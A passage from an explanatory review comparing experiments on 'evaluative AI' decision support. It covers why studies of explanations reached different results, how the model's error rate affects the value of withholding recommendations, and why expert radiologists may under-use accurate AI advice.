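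According to Kornowicz, nobody had tested the skin-diagnosis tool from *Visual Evaluative AI* with users by late 2024.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Stepin and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations helped people understand a model if they knew enough about the subject, but did not help them judge when to trust it. Jung and colleagues warn that what intensive-care clinicians say about an explanation may not match how they use it. A developer who relies on ratings could therefore choose an explanation that people like but that does not improve their decisions.

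Le and colleagues and Kornowicz both measured decisions, but their tasks differed in ways that could explain their opposite results. In the house-price task, people considered six features, with the evidence already on the screen. In the income task there were 20, and the group that represented Miller's approach had to ask for the evidence. Kornowicz also used only four cases per person, to make each one seem important, whereas Le and colleagues used 12. With fewer cases, luck affects each person's score more and a small benefit is harder to detect. Neither experiment included a sentence such as "many factors support a high income and a few oppose it", which might have helped readers with 20 factors.

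The benefit of withholding a recommendation also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the house-price task, showing evidence for every price instead of a recommendation reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and increased disagreement with correct ones by about 7. Suppose these differences held for other models:

| Wrong predictions per 100 | Mistakes no longer followed | Extra correct answers rejected |
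|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 3 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |

The two effects balance when the model is wrong about 24% of the time. Le and colleagues made their model wrong half the time, which favours withholding the recommendation. In Benk and Miller's study, the advice was wrong 30% of the time, close to the balance point, and they found no difference in accuracy. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and people might behave differently with a model they knew to be reliable. But the calculation suggests that withholding a recommendation could make decisions worse when the model is accurate.

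Domain experts may also make the opposite mistake from lay people, who mostly erred in the house-price task by following the model too readily. Le and colleagues cite studies by Fogliato, Gaube and their colleagues in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate. For such experts, evidence against a correct recommendation could be another reason to ignore it.
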